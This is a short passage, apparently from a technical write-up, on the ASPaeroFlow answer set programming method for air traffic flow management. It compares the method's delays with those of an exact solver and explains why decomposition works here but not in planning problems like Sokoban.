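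The trade-off is that ASPaeroFlow's solutions can be far worse than an exact solution, when one can be computed. On one small network with 70 flights, the exact ASP program removed all overloads with a total delay of 57 hours, while the ASPaeroFlow variant that did best on small instances needed 748 hours.

Decomposition works here because ASPaeroFlow can always delay a troublesome flight until all the others have landed, as long as every point on the map can handle at least one flight. Many planning problems have no such fallback. In Sokoban, for example, a partial plan that pushes a box into the wrong corner cannot be completed.
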